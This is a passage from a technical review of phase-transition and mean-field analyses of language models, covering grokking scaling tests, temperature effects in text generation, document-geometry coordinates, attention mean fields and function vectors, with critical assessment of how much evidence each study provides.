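They also treated the negative log-probability of a text at T = 1 as its energy, and calculated a heat capacity, the rate at which the average energy rises with temperature. The heat capacity had peaks or dips near the same temperatures. It was sometimes negative, meaning the average energy fell as the temperature rose. That can't happen in a magnet at equilibrium, but it can in a language model, because the model samples each token without using the energy of the complete text.

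The third control parameter was the training step, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The distribution of attention weights in individual layers changed rapidly at about 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000 steps, and the output also changed more than usual around 80,000. For very short prompts, the change in output peaked sharply at about 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. Arnold and colleagues found that the output was nearly the same at the checkpoints on either side of each peak. The model's behaviour had changed at a single checkpoint and then gone back, so these peaks did not separate two regimes.

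### Why a peak is not enough

Arnold and colleagues define a phase transition broadly as any sudden shift in qualitative behaviour when a control parameter changes. Their method finds such shifts, but the height of a single peak in dissimilarity doesn't distinguish a true transition from a fast smooth change. When the values of the control parameter are close together, the dissimilarity between the distributions at those values is proportional to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how quickly a probability distribution changes with a parameter. Every smooth distribution has a Fisher information, which is highest where the distribution changes fastest.

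The non-interacting spins from earlier have no phase transition, but their Fisher information still has a peak. In a field h, it is 1 − tanh² h for each spin, which is largest at h = 0. The total for N spins is N times as large, so a longer text could likewise produce a taller peak without any interaction between its tokens. In the Curie–Weiss magnet at β = 1, the total grows faster, roughly as N^1.5, so measuring how the peak grows with size could distinguish the two cases. Arnold and colleagues generated ten tokens per text, and they say larger studies are needed to show how the results depend on the number of tokens.

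In finite-size scaling, physicists measure the same order parameter in systems of several sizes and check whether the change sharpens as a transition would require. Near a continuous transition, the range of the control parameter over which the change occurs shrinks as L^(−1/ν), where L is the length of the system and ν is a constant. If ν = 1, doubling the length halves the range. The susceptibility, which reflects how widely the order parameter fluctuates, has a peak that keeps growing with system size at a continuous transition but levels off in a crossover.

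A further check uses the Binder cumulant, U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets denote averages over repeated measurements of the order parameter m. In a large magnet above its critical temperature, m fluctuates around zero in a bell curve, so U is 0. Well below that temperature, m is always close to one of two opposite values, such as 0.66 and −0.66, and U is 2/3. In larger magnets, U changes between these two values over a narrower range of temperatures, and the curves for different sizes all cross near the critical temperature. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains that curves without a common crossing could indicate a crossover, and that a deep minimum in U is a sign of a first-order transition.

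### Finite-size scaling on trained transformers

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran probably the fullest test of this kind on a trained transformer. They studied grokking, or delayed generalisation, in a two-layer network that learns modular addition. The network receives two numbers and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by a prime number p. For p = 59, the answer to 40 + 30 is 11.

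The control parameter is the fraction of all p² possible sums used in training, and the size is p. The order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal representations are in a few directions. Bi and colleagues compute the variance of the representations in each direction, divide the sum of the five largest variances by the sum of the rest, and take the logarithm. If the top five directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, the order parameter is ln 9, or about 2.2.

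One study trained 50 networks for each combination of prime p and training fraction, then repeated the analysis with larger primes and more closely spaced fractions. It used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra parameters, to compare two formulas for the peak in the susceptibility, one that keeps growing with p and one that levels off.

| Measurement | 13 primes, 53 to 251 | 6 primes, 149 to 397 |
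|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage of the growing peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder cumulant, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

An AIC advantage above 10 usually counts as strong evidence, so the results favour a transition over this kind of crossover, but they don't establish the transition's order. The negative minimum in the second column suggests a first-order transition, but the networks should fall into two separate groups near such a transition, and Bi and colleagues found only one.

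The test's weak point is its use of p as the measure of size. Increasing p changes the task, adding possible answers and far more data, while the network's width stays at 128. At a training fraction of 0.4, the network trains on about 1,100 sums when p is 53 and about 63,000 when p is 397. Bi and colleagues chose p because they regard networks of different widths as different classes of system. They also expect the network's limited capacity to interfere if p becomes much larger, so one can't let p go to infinity. The test supports a sharpening boundary for this family of tasks, but it doesn't show whether a change in a language model would sharpen as the model grows.

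*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses p as the size, but examines when grokking happens during training. It reports that, in 350 runs with 500 neurons, the curves for different values of p collapse onto a common curve after rescaling.

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) varied the width of small transformers from 24 to 128. Wang fed the training gradients into a simulation designed for earthquakes, in which a large value can set off a cascade, and measured how the largest cascade grows with the number of weights. The growth exponent fell from about 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 afterwards. But Wang first rescaled time so that every network grokked at the same moment, so the exponent can show that the gradients change at grokking, but not that the change becomes sharper in wider networks.

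*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) trains transformers on an artificial language and varies the number of properties that its objects can have. Dividing the horizontal axis by a suitable power of this number makes the curves for different numbers of properties meet at the transition point. This predicts where the transition will happen for a larger language. However, if the complete curves coincided after such a rescaling, the width of the change would remain a fixed proportion of its position, as it does for exact-match scores.

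Learning seems to become more abrupt with size in one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, in which the model predicts the next state of a row of cells that each depend on their neighbours. With short rows, the loss falls smoothly during training. With longer rows, it stays on a plateau and then drops. If the researchers push the attention scores towards the correct pattern, the model learns immediately even with a row of 512 cells. A phase transition would require learning to become more abrupt with size, as it does here, but testing the scaling would require the width of the drop at each length.

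Several measures changing at the same time is weaker evidence of a phase transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds that word lengths, vocabulary and the statistics of correct words all change between about steps 230 and 250 of training, in five runs with different random starting points. But these measures all come from the same generated text, so they would probably change together in a crossover too.

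### Sampling temperature and the length of a text

The best example of a finite-size test on an actual language model uses the length of the generated text as the size. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi and colleagues generated 10,000 texts at each length and temperature with Pythia-160M. They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured the variance across texts in the share of proper nouns. Their main quantity, τ, is this variance multiplied by the text length N.

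If every word were a proper noun with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the variance of their share of a text of N words would be 0.09/N, and τ would be 0.09 at any length. If each text instead repeats one phrase, the shares differ between texts however long they are, because some phrases contain many proper nouns and others none. If the standard deviation of the shares stays at 0.1, τ is 0.01N, or about 10 for a text of 1,024 words.

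Nakaishi and colleagues found that τ grew in proportion to N below a temperature of about 1 and levelled off above it. Near T = 1, the correlation between proper nouns at different positions fell slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.2, which is typical of a critical point. They found similar results in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages.

The untrained network did not show the pattern. At a temperature of 0.6, τ began to grow with N after about 128 training steps. The variety of repeated patterns, the other sign of order, began to grow with N only after about 1,000 steps.

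This evidence is much stronger than a peak at a single text length, because the toy model that draws words independently would fail the test. However, a model with a fixed context window can't have a strict transition at any temperature above zero. Each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and every token always has some probability, so the model eventually escapes any repetition if it generates for long enough. Correlations must then die away and τ must level off, much as thermal fluctuations always break the order in a chain of spins that interact only with their neighbours. The text length needed for this may be far too great to matter in practice, so the change could still be sharp enough for every real text. Defining a true limit would require the context window to grow along with the text.

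Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that natural language itself is close to a critical point, partly because the trained model predicts real text best near T = 1. This is weak evidence, since training fits the model's probabilities to real text at T = 1, and one would expect the best predictions there with or without a transition. It is more interesting that the change in τ occurs near the same temperature.

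### A threshold at seven billion parameters

In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat claim to find transitions in temperature and in model size. The O(N) model is a generalised model of a magnet in which each spin is an arrow with N components. Sun and Haghighat treat each token's vector as a spin and define the energy of a text from the dot products between its token vectors. They measure this energy in texts of 1,024 tokens from six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

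In all six models, the energy rose with temperature until about T = 1.2, and the text turned from meaningful to nonsensical. Sun and Haghighat call this a second-order transition. They fitted a power law to the energy just below 1.2 and used its exponent to calculate how many dimensions the corresponding magnet would have, getting values between 5.9 and 7.3.

The power-law fit is meant to support the claim of a phase transition, but it already assumes one. A power law can fit a short stretch of many smooth curves, and the formula will convert any exponent in this range into a number of dimensions. Sun and Haghighat did not vary the length of the text to see whether the bend at a temperature of 1.2 became sharper. The agreement between six models suggests that this temperature is a regular feature of the Qwen family, but models of different sizes are different systems, unlike larger and larger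 samples of the same magnet.

Sun and Haghighat's second claim is that above T = 1.2, the energy falls again as the temperature rises in the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but stays high in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. They describe this change at about 7 billion parameters as a phase transition in the phase transition, and interpret it as larger models recognising that they are producing nonsense.

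Sun and Haghighat tested no model between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the fall in energy could shrink gradually and reach zero somewhere in that gap. Models in the same family can differ in design as well as size. The evidence supports their interpretation even less, because a dot product between token vectors measures how similar the vectors are, which doesn't show whether the model can recognise nonsense. Their practical suggestion, to use the energy curve to decide whether a model needs more parameters, could be useful even if these claims are wrong, but someone would have to test it against the results of training larger models.

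### Gradual circuits and hidden jumps

A model's behaviour can also change abruptly while the mechanism behind it changes gradually, or the other way round.

The best-known example of a mechanism that forms gradually is grokking. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer did modular addition by representing numbers as angles and combining their sines and cosines. This circuit grew gradually during training, while the network still did badly on new sums. Test accuracy rose sharply only after the circuit had formed, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it.

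This is compatible with Bi and colleagues' evidence for a transition because the two studies use different control parameters. Nanda and colleagues followed single networks through training time. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of training data and averaged the order parameter over the end of each run. A circuit can grow gradually in every successful run even if a sharp boundary separates the amounts of data that produce the circuit from those that don't.

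A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose a model learns 100 equally important skills one after another, each within 100 steps. The average loss falls by the same amount every 100 steps, so over the full 10,000 steps it looks like a straight line. The induction-head transition was unusual because it was visible in the overall loss.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for hidden changes during training by following the loss on each example separately and grouping examples whose losses change at the same time. Because one example may need several skills, they also divide each change in its loss among different directions in weight space.

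The second method, POLCA, finds the directions in which the overall loss has the greatest curvature at each checkpoint and adds the new ones to a list. For each example, it multiplies the slope of the loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved in that direction, then adds a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.01, the direction accounts for a change of about −0.02 in the loss. Adding up these changes over training gives each example a curve for each direction, and the researchers group curves with similar shapes.

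They tested this on a model that adds two three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss separated the digits of the answer by position. Grouping them with POLCA also recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary loss had not revealed. They report that the method also finds interpretable groups in English text.

These results make a smooth average loss weaker evidence against transitions, but they don't show that the changes it hides are phase transitions. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. Their method is better at finding which examples depend on the same skill than at measuring how suddenly the model acquired it.

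### Crystallisation in post-training

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) apply the idea of a phase transition to post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. They study what happens to a model's random choices in 15 tasks. One task is to name a random digit, and the others involve dice, prime numbers and various ranges of integers.

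They tested two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after training on preferences between answers, and the final version. They gave each model 100 differently worded openings for its answer, from playful to formal, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

In the base models, the distribution of answers depended strongly on the opening, so one opening might favour 7 and another 1. After supervised fine-tuning, all the openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had produced for a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues compare the base model to a liquid, and that base-model distribution to the seed from which a crystal grows.

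The later stages mostly concentrated the answers further. The researchers measured how much probability the models assigned to the smallest set of answers that made up at least 90 per cent of the seed distribution. By the final stage, the average probability was about 1.43 times its base-model value for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3. For random integers between 1 and 500, the set's probability did not rise as expected.

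The answers clearly lose variety, but it is much less clear that this resembles freezing. The experiment has only one checkpoint for each stage, so it cannot show how quickly the answers converged during fine-tuning. It also has no equivalent of system size, so the test for a crossover cannot be applied. A liquid crystallises around a seed because the seed makes it easier for nearby molecules to join, but the only evidence for a seed here is that two distributions look alike.

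The likeness partly results from how Samanta and colleagues chose the seed. They searched the base model's 100 distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's answers, and with so many to choose from, one might be fairly close by chance. They also found that a seed from one family could match the other family after fine-tuning, but they again selected it by comparison with the fine-tuned answers. A more convincing test would be to identify the seed before fine-tuning begins, which they list as an open problem.

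## Whether a few variables are enough for a trained language model

A sharp change in some quantity helps explain a model only if that quantity captures what the model does. In the solvable attention models, a few overlaps determine the output because the theorists gave the models only a few features to learn. A few variables may not determine the output of a language model trained on ordinary text, so researchers have to measure how much of its behaviour those variables capture.

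Two 2026 papers summarize a trained language model's computation using very different numbers of variables. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues reduce everything a model computes about a document at one layer to two numbers. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella keep a large table of averages for every attention head and discard only what depends on the particular context.

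### Two numbers for a document

Each layer of a model holds one vector per token, so a document of 16,000 tokens forms a cloud of 16,000 points. Song and colleagues describe the cloud by two collective coordinates:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the offset between this document's average token vector and the average over all other documents. C is the cloud's covariance matrix, so tr C is the sum of the variances along the cloud's independent directions, and tr C² is the sum of the squared variances.

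The document dimension, d_C, is the effective number of directions in which a document's tokens vary. Suppose the tokens vary in four directions, with variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The variances add up to 10 and their squares to 34, so d_C is 100/34, or about 2.9. If all four variances were equal, d_C would be exactly 4. The document distinguishability, u, measures how far the tokens lie from other documents compared with their own spread. If that distance is 2 in this example, u is 4/√34, or about 0.69.

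Neither number changes if we rotate all the vectors or multiply them by a constant, so Song and colleagues can put models of different widths on the same map. They ran 96 books, scientific papers and government reports through eight trained models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they did 156 untrained runs, in which they replaced the weights inside the same models' layers with random numbers of various sizes.

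In the trained models, typical documents entered the same small region of the map, around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, about a tenth of the way through the layers and stayed there. Most untrained runs moved away from this region. When the random weights were small, the tokens of a document usually became nearly identical, which gives a large u and a small d_C. When the weights were large, the documents usually became hard to tell apart and their tokens varied in very many directions. Song and colleagues count 58 untrained runs with the first outcome, 90 with the second, and 8 that ended in the same region as the trained models.

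They call the central region the working phase and its surroundings the drifting phase. To draw the boundary, they labelled every deep-layer point from a trained model "working" and every one from an untrained run "drifting", then classified each position on the map by its 2,000 nearest points. Trained models therefore lie in the working phase largely by definition, but how closely they cluster is a real finding. Their typical distance from the group's centre is 0.085 on a logarithmic scale where 1 is a factor of ten, or a factor of about 1.2 in one coordinate. For groups of untrained runs with the same type and size of random weights, the typical distance is between 0.28 and 1.38, or a factor of 1.9 to 24.

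### Why trained models stay in place

Some untrained runs pass through the central region without stopping, so position alone does not separate the two groups. Song and colleagues therefore treat the layers as successive steps of a moving particle. If x_t is the position after layer t on the logarithmic map and v_t is the step that led there, the next step is

v_{t+1} = α v_t + F(x_t) + η_t

The term α v_t carries over part of the previous step. F is the average push at that position, and η_t is a fluctuation that contains everything else.

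In the untrained runs, the central point is a saddle, so the push leads back to it from some directions and away from it in others. In the trained models, the central point is a stable node, and the push leads back to it from every direction. This restoring effect is gentle, shrinking the gap between two documents' paths by about 1 per cent per layer, or a fifth over 20 layers. In the untrained runs, the gap grows by about 2 per cent per layer.

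The coefficient α is 0.29 for the untrained runs and approximately zero for the trained models. Song and colleagues conclude that in trained models, propagation from layer to layer depends only on the preceding state. This is true in the sense that knowing the previous step doesn't improve the forecast, but the forecast is poor either way because the average push in these models is typically only half as large as the fluctuations. The two coordinates predict where documents end up on the map much better than they predict how the next layer moves any one document.

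### What the coordinates say about predictions

Song and colleagues tested one link between the coordinates and the content of the vectors. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of the 96 documents a token came from, using only the token's vector at one layer. The classifier's accuracy rose with E = u/(√d_C + u), which is roughly the average cosine similarity between two tokens of the same document. At the central point, E is about 0.09. On logarithmic scales, a power law in E accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the classifier's sensitivity across 155 layers of five models.

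The coordinates therefore indicate how much information a token's vector carries about its source. Song and colleagues did not test whether the coordinates also carry information about which token the model will predict next. The coordinates can't determine that prediction, because the model computes its logits from the direction of the final vector, and rotating the whole cloud would change the logits without changing u or d_C. A cookbook and a tax report could have the same two coordinates even though the model predicts entirely different words for them.

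The coordinates also don't measure ability. The eight trained models have nearly the same coordinates even though they range from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and eight random networks that can't predict text at all fall in the same region. For now, the map mainly separates trained networks from untrained ones. That could still be useful, for example in choosing the size of the initial weights. Networks are known to train most easily when they start near the boundary between collapse and noise, and Song and colleagues find that the untrained runs near this boundary already lie close to the central point.

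### The transition in Pythia-1.4B

Song and colleagues followed one training run of Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints, using the training step as the control parameter. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer points in the working phase jumped from almost zero to a large majority. In the same interval, α dropped from roughly 0.5 to about zero. They interpret this as a phase transition.

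There is no checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps. The rate at which paths converge turned positive afterwards, without a jump. A single run of one model can't show whether the change would sharpen in a larger system. Song and colleagues expect the band where the two phases overlap to narrow in deeper networks, which someone could test.

The network's position is also misleading at the start of training. At step 0, before any training, 89 per cent of the deep-layer points already lay in the working phase. Song and colleagues assign this checkpoint to the drifting phase because its path was still moving steadily in one direction. The final model settled at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27, some distance from the eight other models, although it also read only 2,048 tokens of each document instead of 16,384. Position is therefore a less convenient order parameter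 than magnetisation, because it needs so much interpretation at both ends of training.

### The average behaviour of an attention head

Adler and colleagues keep far more detail. Their unit is the token type, an entry in the model's vocabulary such as "October". Each time the word occurs in a large body of text, its vector differs because the context differs. The average of these vectors at one layer is the type's centroid.

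For every head, they measure how much attention a token of type s places on tokens of type t, averaged over the whole body of text. This table of averages, P, is the corpus mean field. The head's average contribution to type s is then approximately

ẑ_s = Σ_t P_st v(c_t)

where c_t is the centroid of type t and v is the head's value map, which turns the vector it attends to into the vector it writes. Suppose a head at "October" places on average 0.6 of its attention on "in", 0.3 on "cold" and 0.1 on "October" itself. If the values are the single numbers 1, −2 and 5, the average contribution is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.5.

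This would be exact if the attention a type receives were uncorrelated with the value it carries in that context, and if applying the value map to an average vector gave the same result as averaging the map's outputs for the individual vectors. Neither condition is strictly true in a trained model, and much of the paper examines where they fail.

The name can cause confusion with the mean-field theories of Poc-López and Aguilera and others, which become exact as a network's size approaches infinity. Here the model is finite and already trained, and the average is over texts instead of interacting units.

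To predict how the centroids change from layer to layer, Adler and colleagues run the averages through the whole model:

1. Start with the input vector of each token type.
2. Use the formula above to calculate what each head in the layer adds to it.
3. Add these contributions to the type's vector.
4. Apply the layer's feed-forward block once to the result.
5. Repeat with the next layer's tables.

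Once the tables are available, the calculation uses no text and no corrections from the real model, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

### How well the averages predict

They estimated the tables from up to 2 million tokens of web text for the 1,000 most common token types, which make up about two thirds of all positions. They scored each prediction by its cosine similarity with the measured centroid after subtracting the average of all types. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages over all layers.

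| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus mean field | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Each type processed alone, without context | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Attention replaced by how often words occur near each other | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Same average attention for every query type | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| First layer's tables reused in every layer | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

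The corpus mean field does best in all three models. Its lead is smallest over simple word counts in GPT-2 and Gemma, which suggests that much of what attention does on average follows from which words occur together. (The low score for word counts in Qwen comes from a numerical instability in the first layer, so it says little about the counts themselves.)

Even when cosine similarity is high, the predicted positions can be substantially wrong. The average error is 43 per cent of a centroid's typical distance from the centre of all the types in GPT-2, and 64 per cent in Qwen. The calculation is also markedly less accurate for two Llama models. Adler and colleagues trace this to the feed-forward blocks, where applying a strongly curved function to an average gives the wrong answer. When they started each layer from the correct centroids, the attention part of the prediction was about as accurate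 in Llama as in the other models.

The corpus mean field doesn't reduce the model to a few variables. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and each head's table for 1,000 types has a million entries, which makes 144 million averages. That is more than the model's roughly 124 million weights, and the calculation still uses the model's value maps and feed-forward blocks in full. Adler and colleagues instead remove the dependence on context. Their result shows that fixed tables can predict the average path of a common word through the network, which is a different kind of simplification from describing a magnet by its magnetisation.

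### Replacing attention during training

Adler and colleagues also put the averages into working models, to test them on predicting text rather than average vectors. They used a version of the mean field that depends on which tokens are present. If a token's average attention to three types is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 whenever they occur, and those three types make up the context, the head's attention is rescaled to sum to 1, giving 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The head then combines the average values of the three types with these weights, regardless of the order of the tokens.

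They replaced the output of every head in this way at 19 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They did this for the 1,000 most common token types, which cover 65 per cent of positions, and kept the model's own attention for the remaining tokens. Extending the replacement to 4,000 types, which cover 80 per cent of positions, did not change the pattern.

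For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), while training had already reduced it by more than three nats. A three-nat drop means the probability of the correct token has risen about twentyfold on a typical prediction.

This result arises because the heads had hardly begun to select anything early in training. Their attention was already close to an average, so replacing it with one made little difference. The attention a head gave to different token types varied by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start, compared with more than 20 at the end. During the early period, the model was learning in its value maps, feed-forward blocks and embeddings.

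The gap began to open around step 128 and widened steeply between roughly steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. It then kept growing until the end of training. It opened after the same number of tokens in all three models, even though the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. The final models' true losses fall with size, but their losses with averaged attention are similar, so the mean field does not capture what the larger models gain from their size.

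In Pythia-1.4B, which both groups studied, Song and colleagues' jump occurs between steps 256 and 512, after the gap starts to open and before the induction period begins. The two measurements could reflect parts of the same reorganisation. Song and colleagues mention the formation of induction heads as a similar abrupt change, but the dates suggest that their coordinates respond to something earlier.

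### What the averages leave out

Given the context A B C A B, an induction head predicts C because C followed the earlier B. Shuffling the context removes this prediction, but the mean field gives the same output for any order. The mean field therefore can't represent this kind of in-context learning, and anything the head contributes to it must appear in the difference between the head's actual output and the mean-field prediction.

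Adler and colleagues split that difference into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual values, which occur when the tokens a head attends to have picked up information from this context. Suppose a head normally gives 0.2 of its attention to one token and 0.8 to another, and their average values are 1 and 0. The mean-field prediction for the output is then 0.2. In a particular text, the head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value there is 1.5, while the second token's value stays at 0, so the output is 1.35. The difference is 1.15, of which unusual attention accounts for 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 and the unusual value for 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

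They measured the deviation on four kinds of prompt as one minus the cosine similarity between the real and predicted outputs. In GPT-2, it averaged 0.46 on repeated random sequences, which call for induction, and 0.37 on few-shot prompts, in which the model has to infer a task from five examples. It averaged 0.29 on ordinary web text. Replacing attention with the mean field raised the loss by about 9 to 10 nats on the first two kinds of prompt and by 2.4 nats on web text.

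Random sequences with no repetition also had a deviation of 0.29, although there was nothing to learn from them. Such sequences are very different from the text used to compute the averages, so they produce unusual attention patterns. A large deviation is therefore a sign that a head is responding to its context, but not necessarily learning from it. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by their deviation on ordinary text, the top twenty included three induction heads and five heads that help copy names, but also five that transmit information about position.

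The ranking also separates the two parts of the induction circuit, with the copy heads that supply the induction heads near the bottom. A copy head always attends to the preceding token, so its average over many texts records which words tend to precede which, and the tables already contain that. Examining only the heads with large deviations would therefore find the induction heads, which retrieve information, but miss the copy heads that store it.

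### One vector for a task

The deviations can also be useful. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few attention heads carry a "function vector" for a task. If one averages each of these heads' outputs over prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", adds the averages together and inserts the sum while the model processes the prompt "good:", the model tends to answer "bad". They found the heads by transplanting each head's output into prompts with scrambled answers and measuring how much this restored the correct answer, a method called causal mediation.

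Adler and colleagues chose heads by the size of their deviation on the task prompts, which takes one run of the model per prompt. They inserted the deviations instead of the full outputs. The table gives the percentage of new questions Gemma-2-2B answered correctly.

| Task | Heads chosen by causal mediation, full outputs | Heads chosen by deviation, deviations | Heads chosen by causal mediation, deviations |
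|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| Capital of a country | 91 | 1 | 91 |
| Past tense | 47 | 93 | 87 |
| Language of a country | 27 | 37 | 40 |
| Currency of a country | 7 | 0 | 38 |
| English to French | 0 | 26 | 10 |

The mean-field method beats the established one on four tasks but fails almost completely on capitals and currencies. The two methods share only two or three of their ten heads. Subtracting the average seems to be the more dependable improvement, since it never does worse than using the full outputs when causal mediation selects the heads. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the two complete methods perform equally well.

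With the vector inserted, GPT-2 Small answered all 120 test questions with the name of a capital city, but almost never the right one. The vector specified only the category of the answer, and the model could not supply the correct city.

A function vector is the closest thing in this work to an order parameter for a behaviour in a real language model. Adding this single direction to the activations at one layer can make the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. The vector specifies which task to perform, but the model's weights still hold the list of capitals and the rules for the past tense.

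### Too many features to count

One objection to the whole approach is that the number of terms to calculate grows exponentially with the number of features. In Poc-López and Aguilera's one-bit model, the update for an infinitely large network sums over every combination of signs that the features can take. With M features there are 2^M combinations, or 8 for the three features they simulated and about a billion for thirty. They restrict this form of the calculation to a limited number of patterns. But researchers have extracted dictionaries from large language models that list millions of features, which are directions in the model's vectors that seem to stand for recognisable things.

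The exponential sum is less of an obstacle than it appears. In a network of finite width, one can replace it with the original sum over a token's entries, which has only one term per entry. For an infinitely wide network, one could average over a random sample, and 10,000 draws would keep the error to about 0.01.

The number of variables is a more serious problem. The widest model in Song and colleagues' set represents each token as a vector of 5,120 numbers. With a million features and one overlap for each, the summary would be almost 200 times as long as that vector. Each overlap also has a random error of about 1/√N, where N is the length of the vector. These errors hardly matter with three features, but they add up when the number of features is comparable to N.

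Only a small share of a dictionary's features are active on any one token, so real models are closer to having a short summary than this count suggests. But the active features change from token to token, so a theory would need to predict which features are active as well as their values.

### The theorists' replies

One reply comes from the theory of spin glasses, which physicists developed for systems with many conflicting patterns. Suppose a classic Hopfield network of N units stores N/10 random patterns and its current state matches one of them. That pattern contributes +1 or −1 to each unit's input. The others together contribute noise with a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32, so fewer than one unit in a thousand receives the wrong sign. We can follow the network's state using only its overlap with the matching pattern and a few numbers that describe the noise, however many patterns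 cause it.

Poc-López and Aguilera leave this extension of their theory to future work. It is difficult because the theory treats the other patterns as random and unrelated, whereas features of language are related in many ways, and a feature that is background noise for one prediction may determine the next.

Theories of learning have a similar limitation. The exact thresholds that Troiani and colleagues calculated hold for low-rank weights. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) studies heads whose rank grows with the dimension of the token vectors. It proves that in the limit of large dimension, finitely many order parameters still determine the average error on new data. But these order parameters do not in general determine their own changes during training. Those changes depend on further averages, whose changes depend on still others, and no fixed finite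 list is enough.

A few variables may describe how well an attention model performs at one point in training without predicting how training will change it next. The same problem arises in a simpler process, where each number in a list shrinks at a rate equal to its square. The lists (1, 1) and (0, 2) both have an average of 1, but the first average falls at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 2. To predict the average, we need the average square, and to predict the average square, we need the average cube.

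Another reply is that each behaviour may depend on only a few variables of its own, so one short list need not cover the whole model. The function vectors fit this view. So do the findings of *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), which examines how Qwen2.5-1.5B represents the digits, the months and a series of size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". The model represents each set in a low-dimensional space arranged by rank, though the pattern is weaker for the months, which form a cycle. The three spaces differ, and the model seems to have no general direction for order.

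Describing each behaviour with a few variables makes it easier to study, but doesn't shorten the description of the whole model. If 10,000 behaviours each needed their own three variables, the full list would have 30,000. Researchers would have to discover each set separately and know which one applies to a given text. By contrast, one variable is enough for every question about a magnet's regime.

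A single low-dimensional space might describe a broader range of a model's activity. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tracked how the internal states of eight language models changed from sentence to sentence as they reasoned through problems, across about 40,000 such steps. Forty directions captured about half of the variance, although the models' state vectors have thousands of entries. This is a considerable reduction, but the remaining half may matter as much. Baker and colleagues found the induction circuit in a pattern that accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance in their measurements, so a summary that keeps only the largest variations could easily discard the mechanism a researcher is looking for.

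### What has been compressed so far

Two numbers can describe the broad geometry of a document inside a trained model and distinguish the model from most random networks. A single vector can select some simple tasks. The average path of a common word is also predictable, but the prediction uses tables with more entries than a small model has weights. It is therefore more a regularity of the model than a compression into a few variables.

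Nobody has yet used a few variables to describe how a trained model uses a particular context to choose its next token. Adler and colleagues' experiments suggest that this part of the computation, which includes in-context learning, grows throughout training and accounts for most of the advantage of larger models. A direct test would be to keep only k variables at each layer, have the model predict ordinary text from them, and measure how the loss falls as k increases. If the loss came close to the full model's at a small k, the sceptics' count of features would no longer matter much.

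## Whether a phase transition explains behaviour or only marks it

Even if a few variables did summarise a language model, we would still have to ask what we learn when one of them jumps. The jump may only show when something changed. It may also let us predict a change that has not happened yet, or tell us which mechanism caused it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

- Marker: something changed here. The measure should also detect changes in models that the researchers did not use to design it.
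- Forecast: something will change there. The researchers have to state the threshold before anyone has seen it.
- Explanation: behaviour changed because one mechanism replaced another. An intervention that moves the order parameter alone should change behaviour in the way the theory predicts.

A barometer is useful for forecasting a storm but doesn't explain it, since holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm.

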